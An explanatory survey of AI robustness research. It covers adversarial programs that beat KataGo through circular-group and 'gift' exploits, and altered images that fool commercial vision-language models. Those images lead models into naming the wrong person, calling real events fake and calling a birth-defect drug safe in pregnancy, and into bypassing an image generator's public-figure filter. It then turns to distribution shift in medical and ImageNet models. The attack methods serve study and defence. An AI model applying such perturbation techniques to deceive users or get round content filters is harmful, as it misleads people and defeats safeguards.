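Image classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, so tiny changes might fool them only because they are not yet accurate enough. If so, better models would become robust without special effort. Go was a good test of this idea because the best Go programs were already far stronger than people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin had chosen the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

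Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give further reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while an attacker of an image classifier can alter every pixel. Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, but a Go program should not face that trade-off, since perfect play works against every opponent. KataGo also learns by playing against itself, so it always trains against an opponent that is trying to win.

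The worst case for a game player is its exploitability. If $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the share of games that an opponent $\pi'$ wins against the player $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the share the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)-v^*$$

When the players take each colour equally often, $v^*$ is one half, so if an opponent wins 97% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47. Nobody can compute the maximum for a game with about $10^{172}$ positions, so a successful opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy with an exploitability of zero. Nobody knew how close real self-play came to this until researchers trained programs to look for KataGo's mistakes.

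### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network rates the possible next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and chooses a better move than the network would alone. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

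In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched for a move, it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network rather than with its own, as a program does in self-play. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position without seeing its parameters.

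The adversary would have learned slowly if it lost every game, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo that the developers had published. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. After it could beat the strongest network, they gradually gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, an area does not count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area, KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed and won on points. When KataGo's network played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo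 from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got an adversary with a quite different strategy. It won all 1,048 games against the network alone, without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

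This adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo themselves. The researchers therefore had not simply trained a stronger Go program.

### Why KataGo misjudges circular groups

Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines of the board form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of its own where KataGo will surround it with a large ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

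KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained the likely cause in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. But an eye is false if the opponent can break apart the stones around it. As a rule of thumb, this is the case when the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to the eye.

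The rule fails for a group that loops back on itself. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, both eyes look false but work as real ones, because the stones around them are connected through the rest of the loop. Such loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network evaluates them like ordinary groups. Wu noted that people also find the two-headed dragon confusing at first, but usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

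Self-play may have left KataGo's mistake uncorrected. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the training games contain no evidence that the evaluation was wrong. Tseng and colleagues suggest a cause like this but have not tested it directly.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mistake inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The network's activity was similar in both positions up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. When KataGo's developers later trained it on circular groups, the same parts changed in a similar way. The flaw may therefore involve a small part of the network, but this finding does not yet explain it.

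### More search, other programs and a human player

Extra search makes KataGo stronger, but it reduced the adversary's win rate only slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used one million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games (give or take about 13 percentage points) when it used ten million. Ten million visits is roughly 2,400 times the search used in the 97.3% result, and takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

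Training made KataGo much better at Go but also more vulnerable to a particular adversary. That adversary, which beat KataGo's strongest network, also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier, weaker one.

The adversary won 6.1% of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and so should not win any games at this level. It had also never played either program before, and its search wrongly assumed that they would reply as KataGo would.

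A person could adapt the strategy better. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and used its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Three years later the world's best player needed to receive two handicap stones to win a match by ordinary means, although against a newer KataGo. Other people used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

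### Defences that hold until the next attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a circular group under attack. This mild form of adversarial training worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing circular groups.

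Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. They wanted a program that does not make game-losing mistakes a person would avoid, and that no opponent trained with little compute can reliably beat.

Their first targets were KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had been trained on circular groups for more than twice as long. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. The researchers estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another retrained adversary, which used longer and larger rings, won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

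They also found a new weakness that did not involve rings. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. That recapture would recreate an earlier position, which the rules of Go forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks forbidden moves, and the exchange would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture were legal. This adversary won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

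#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued this way for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, usually losing only a few games in a hundred.

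The final KataGo was less successful against new adversaries. The ninth adversary, which had trained against it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, not used in the nine rounds, won 81% at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the KataGo it attacked. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make attacks trained with little computation less effective against a program that searches deeply.

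Every adversary in the series attacked a ring of stones. The adversaries varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it, but a person would find all the versions about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to answer each version without learning the general idea.

#### A different kind of network

The third defence changed the network's design to see whether that was the fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might judge a group piece by piece and miss that the pieces form a ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every point can draw on information from every other point in a single layer. It played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals.

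A retrained adversary won 78% of games against the transformer-based Go program at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played that program, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional design, though a much larger transformer might behave differently.

| KataGo version or other program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
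| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
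| After nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The adversaries were trained for different amounts, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a web summary of the 2024 experiments, reports that the adversary with the 65% result won only 27% of games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits.

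Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% for a purely convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. However, these games were a fixed set of attacks, and Tseng and colleagues had found fixed attacks easy to defend against. Both networks had learned from a million human games, so a network can acquire the weakness without self-play. Human games may also contain too few rings.

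Wu said that by March 2026 KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers had added so many examples by hand. He still called the underlying research problem unsolved. No collection of examples can cover every combination of a group's size, the number and kind of its eyes, and the number of other groups it is fighting. KataGo's developers have since released a transformer-based network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Given the experiment with the vision transformer, the new network may still misjudge some rings.

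#### What Go shows about skill and robustness

Even in Go, where conditions were favourable, skill did not automatically bring robustness. A program far better than any person can still lose to a plan that an amateur can learn. Skill did help in one respect, since deeper search lowered the adversary's win rate against almost every network and meant that new adversaries took more compute to train.

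The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the experiments gave the adversary a frozen opponent and an enormous number of games. Nobody has tested a human Go champion this way, and a champion might have blind spots too. A champion would also start to change tactics after a few strange defeats. Wang and colleagues argue that a frozen opponent is realistic because companies usually release models with fixed parameters. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender during use and training it against a much wider variety of opponents. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help the defence.

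### Altered pictures and commercial models

Pelrine's wins against programs other than KataGo showed that an attack developed on an open system can work against other systems. Adversarial images made to fool one network have also fooled others since the digit experiments of 2013. By 2026, people relied on commercial vision-language models to check news photographs and choose products.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models as stand-ins for these commercial models, most of which have secret parameters. CLIP represents a picture as a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures with similar content. The researchers used basic gradient methods from a decade ago to alter photographs so that their lists resembled those of a different picture or phrase. In most tests they kept to the usual perturbation budget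 of 8/255. They deliberately avoided newer methods to find the least that an attacker could achieve.

They then showed the altered photographs to commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and models from Google's Gemini 3 family. In one test they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which made 90 images. In another they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the first moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real.

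| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the person the attacker chose | Called a real event fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | – | – | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people | 67.5% |
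| Claude Opus 4.6 | declines to identify people | declines to identify people | 37.5% |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Success also depended on whether the two people shared traits such as gender and race. The test with historical photographs is too small to rank the models, since each model's 40 answers came from only eight pictures. But seven of the eight pictures misled every model at least once in five attempts.

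The other tests involved more dangerous mistakes. The researchers altered a picture of an acne drug that causes severe birth defects to make models mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. Five of six models called the drug safe in pregnancy every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual, because the drug's name was on the box and the models read text well.

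The ability to read text gives these models some protection that a plain image classifier lacks, much as search partly protects Go programs. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model, probably because the models could read the text. Altering the whole screenshot made two of six models name the wrong person for one article and five of six for another, but the attack failed again when the question directed a model to the article's text.

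### Why safety training does not help

Developers train chatbots to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. People who try to get around this training usually attack the model's behaviour, for example with text that causes it to break its rules. Researchers automated such text attacks in 2023, and the *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that safeguards against some of the most dangerous uses can still consistently be bypassed.

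The altered pictures make the model misidentify what is shown without changing how it behaves. A model that mistakes a dangerous drug for a pregnancy supplement and calls it safe is giving an honest and helpful answer about the wrong product. More training in honesty would not change the answer, because the error occurs before the model composes it. A reputation for honesty makes the attack more useful, since people are more likely to believe the answer.

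Filters that depend on recognising a picture fail for the same reason. One of Google's image generators refused every request to make a new picture of a public figure from an ordinary photograph. After the researchers altered the photographs to resemble invented faces, it accepted 86 of 100 requests. In a sample the researchers checked, most of the generated pictures still clearly showed the public figure.

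A rule against naming people gave only partial protection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify people in photographs, but both named the wrong person in every attempt with one of the altered news articles, even though its headline gave the correct name. The attack can produce only answers that would be honest for some other picture. For example, no picture would make a model with access to current news answer "Who died today?" with the name of a living celebrity.

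### Whether the attacks matter in practice

For years critics asked what harm adversarial examples did outside the laboratory. The classic demonstrations made a classifier call a panda a gibbon, but a real attacker usually has simpler methods. Someone who wants to confuse a self-driving car, for example, can put a visible sticker on a road sign. The losses in Go also hurt nobody. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this criticism of the earlier work.

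They reply that people now use these models differently. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine sees an ordinary photograph and a confident answer, with no sign that the model has responded to something else. This makes an invisible change useful to the attacker in a way that a sticker is not. The attacker can also prepare several versions, test them privately and publish only one that works. If each version independently had a 22% chance of success, the lowest rate in the table for naming a chosen person, at least one of ten would work 92% of the time.

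The reply shows that such attacks are feasible, but not that they are common or do much harm. The experiments measured the models' answers, not what people then believed or bought. The researchers describe public attacks of this kind as a possibility. They also chose their pictures by hand, and attentive users can notice some of the changes at high resolution. A long answer may give the attack away by naming the wrong object. Anyone who wants to spread a false story can still write a false caption, which takes less work and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

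Adversarial images are more concerning when a model acts on pictures that nobody examines closely. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $50 watch next to a $440 one, and all of them recommended the expensive watch. After the researchers altered the cheap watch's picture to resemble a Rolex, all of them recommended the cheap one. Sellers have an obvious motive to do this, already upload their own product pictures, and can gain even if it works on only some shopping assistants. Using a false caption instead would be harder, because an assistant can check a written claim against other sources more easily than it can check its reading of a picture. When the researchers tried reverse image searches on altered photographs, the search engines also returned wrong results.

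Some protections do not require solving adversarial robustness. A model can describe what it sees before it gives a verdict, so that a user can notice a mismatch. Cameras can cryptographically sign photographs to tie them to the device that took them, which would help with news pictures. Platforms can label a model's judgement of an image as unreliable or limit how widely it spreads. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings in February 2026 to xAI, whose Grok model answers questions about pictures on the social network X, and had received no response when they published.

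## Image and medical models on data from new sources, 2018 to 2026

Models also make mistakes on unaltered images, especially images from sources that the developers did not use in training. A hospital that buys an X-ray model runs this risk even if no one is trying to fool the model.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, such as a scan, and $y$ the right answer, such as a diagnosis. The data follow a joint distribution that can be split in two ways:

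$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Researchers name a distribution shift after the part that changes. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so the same kind of tumour can have a different colour on the slide. In label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but look the same on a scan. In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same scan has a different correct answer. This happens if one hospital records COVID-19 whenever a laboratory test is positive, and another only when a radiologist sees signs of it on the X-ray.

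Real data often combine all three. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but on 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, so many of them probably had pneumonia. But the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospitals' equipment and image processing differed too.

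Label shift, a change in how common a disease is, can by itself make nearly all of a model's positive results false. Zech and colleagues trained a model on Mount Sinai images and set its threshold for flagging X-rays at each hospital so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48% of the flagged X-rays showed pneumonia. If the model had made errors at the same rates at the NIH, where pneumonia was much rarer, only 2% of the flagged X-rays would have shown it. The actual figure was 1.4%, so the rarity of the disease explains almost all of the fall.

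Medical researchers usually report a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s^+>s^-)+\tfrac12\,P(s^+=s^-)$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, so it allows fairer comparisons between hospitals, but it does not show what share of a model's alarms are correct. The Mount Sinai model's AUC fell only from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 48% to 1.4%.

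### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a model on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. It performed about as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as on new images from each of the hospitals it had trained on, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 when the new images from those two hospitals were combined, so comparing Indiana with that figure overstates the loss at an unfamiliar hospital. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

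The combined score was so high because the hospital alone predicts pneumonia fairly well. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Given one random image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly about 73% of the time and ties them about 25% of the time. Ties count as half, so its AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

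A network can easily learn this rule from the image. One trained to identify the hospital was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the markers differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the source without them, because on average almost three quarters of the regions of an NIH image were each enough on their own to do so with at least 95% certainty. The hospital was a shortcut, like the position of the stars and moons in the toy example of Geirhos and colleagues.

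Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models used this shortcut by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in the set had pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
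| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on held-back images from the same hospitals and the worse it did on images from other hospitals. A developer who relied on the first test would have chosen the worst of the three models for use elsewhere.

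#### COVID-19

In early 2020 many research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and many reported high accuracy. They often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a model could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their model did well on unseen images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

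Markers and patient position had a large effect on the model's answers. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by a factor of about a million. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top of the picture raised the odds about 700-fold. Randomly chosen patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

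DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether concept shift explained the gap, since images in publications are more likely to show visible disease than images of all patients with a positive laboratory test. They relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with signs of disease visible to a radiologist counted as positive, and the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap. Models trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others also had it, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

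Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. If both hospitals position patients with COVID-19 differently from other patients for X-rays, a model that detects the position will do well at both. Zech and colleagues give a similar example for collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. Such a model could pass tests at many hospitals but would miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

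According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable radiology models, and shortcut learning was a major cause. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. They found such differences in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

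### A sepsis alarm tested outside the company

The same problem affects models that use medical records instead of images. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, offered hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted it widely before outsiders published much about its accuracy. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

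Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. The lowest value means it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of this variation may come from concept shift, because researchers define sepsis and its onset differently.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while the second trains on each hospital's own records. Local training avoids much of the shift between hospitals but does not make the model robust to it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92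 over 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. This is much higher than the first version's 0.63 in Michigan, though the studies differ in method. The second version still raised many alarms, most of them false, so the study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and silence some of its alerts.

### A new test set for ImageNet

The medical models did badly partly because their training data came from a few very different places, but accuracy can also fall when researchers make the new data as similar to the old as they can. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test images. They collected photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and asked paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object. Models were 11 to 14 percentage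 points less accurate on the new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower.

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. If $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, $D$ and $D'$ the populations they came from, and $L$ the error rate on each, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

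The last part is the luck of the draw, which is unlikely to exceed one point with 10,000 images. The first part comes from reusing the old test set. Researchers had compared their models on the same images for years, so they might have chosen designs that suited those images in particular. In that case, recent models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. They actually improved slightly more:

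$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2$$

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.11 percentage points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This comparison cannot rule out that reuse of the old test set contributed equally to every model's drop in accuracy. But a difference between the populations the two test sets were drawn from is a more likely explanation.

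The difference depended on how easily people recognise the object. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers selected each image, and built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs. All three sets contained correctly labelled images. The average share was 73% for ImageNetV2, 85% for the second set and 93% for the third. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2, 3.2 points lower on the second set and 2.1 points higher on the third.

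ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet in the share of workers who selected each image for its class. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it did not. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured shares were noisy. If eight of ten workers select a photograph from an unfiltered pool with many poor pictures, fewer than 80% of a larger group would probably select it. An ImageNet picture with the same score has already passed an earlier selection, so its true share is probably higher. Matching pictures by their noisy scores therefore makes the new set harder. In a simple version of the paper's model, with ten workers per image, 29% of the new test set is still distributed like the unfiltered pool.

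When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so most of the drop came from harder pictures. However, people seem to cope with these pictures better than the models did. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both test sets.

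### Accuracy on the line

The drop in accuracy was also surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a new source, and for many pairs of datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it only along this line.

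The line is straightest on a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model of why this might be. Suppose the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model of skill $s$ gets a picture of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all the pictures gives

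$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides gives a linear function of $s$ for each test set, so the two accuracies are also linearly related on the probit scale. If the new pictures are harder by 0.33 units on that scale, a model with 76% accuracy falls to 65%, and one with 90% falls to 83%. The better model loses 7 points instead of 11, even though it has no special robustness.

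The pattern also appeared in parts of WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. One task is to classify land use in satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Across 162 models, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on the later images, measured in the region where each model did worst. In another task, identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras in new places, the line explained 88.1% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among the others.

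The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data disappeared in the medical task that Miller and colleagues studied. Models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so a high score at the familiar hospitals was little help in choosing a model for a new one. Training on deliberately varied versions of the images reduced this spread but did not remove it.

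Models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data when the training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in experiments in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They also proved that, for a linear classifier, the same combination can lead to large errors on new data.

### CLIP and effective robustness

If accuracy on new data usually rises along a line, a method that improves both scores may have made the model better in general without making it more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model is above the line. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be its accuracy on the usual test set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ the accuracy that the line predicts. Its effective robustness is

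$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used methods intended to increase robustness. Few of these methods helped with photographs from new sources. Adversarial training raised effective robustness to small changes between video frames by about 5 to 7 points, but the models were less accurate on the difficult frames than models trained without it. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of shift, and the gains on new datasets were small. The best of the more accurate models had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

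A year later OpenAI reported much larger gains for CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, because both had 76.2% accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test.

The line from Recht and colleagues predicts how a model with this score should do on ImageNetV2:

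$$1.11\times 76.2-20.2=64.4$$

ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, so its effective robustness was −0.1 points. CLIP scored 70.1%, for an effective robustness of 5.7 points, so its accuracy fell about half as much as expected.

The differences were larger on two other test sets. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in a variety of scenes, ResNet-101 got 32.6% right and CLIP 72.3%. On ImageNet-A the figures were 2.7% and 77.1%, but this comparison favours CLIP because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did about as badly as chance on ImageNet-A, while more accurate ones improved quickly. ResNet-101's low score is therefore partly a result of how the test set was made, and the 40-point gap on ObjectNet is better evidence.

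#### Robust, or familiar with the test

Critics objected that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million internet pictures, may have seen many like those in the tests. Sketches and strange camera angles are common on the internet but rare in ImageNet. On this view, the new pictures were unfamiliar only to ResNet-101, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP copes better with unfamiliar data.

Later experiments partly supported the objection. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training pictures. Learning from captions instead of labels made little difference when the pictures were the same. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the stronger claim that CLIP did well because its training data contained close matches to the test pictures. They trained CLIP again on a large internet dataset after removing the pictures that were more similar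 to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. Its accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so close matches cannot explain most of the advantage.

The same group later removed whole styles, such as drawings and paintings, from the training data, and CLIP then did much worse on pictures in those styles. CLIP evidently needed to train on pictures of the same general kind as the test pictures, though not on near-copies of them. Training on more kinds of pictures therefore helps users, because fewer of their pictures will be unfamiliar to the model, but it helps less at a hospital whose scans are unlike anything on the internet.

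### Vision-language models in 2026

Companies now train vision-language models on even more data and rarely disclose what it contains, so outsiders cannot easily find pictures from a source that is new to the models. In 2026, one group of researchers dealt with this problem by choosing objects that are hard for models to recognise, another by distorting the pictures, and a third by adding something irrelevant to them.

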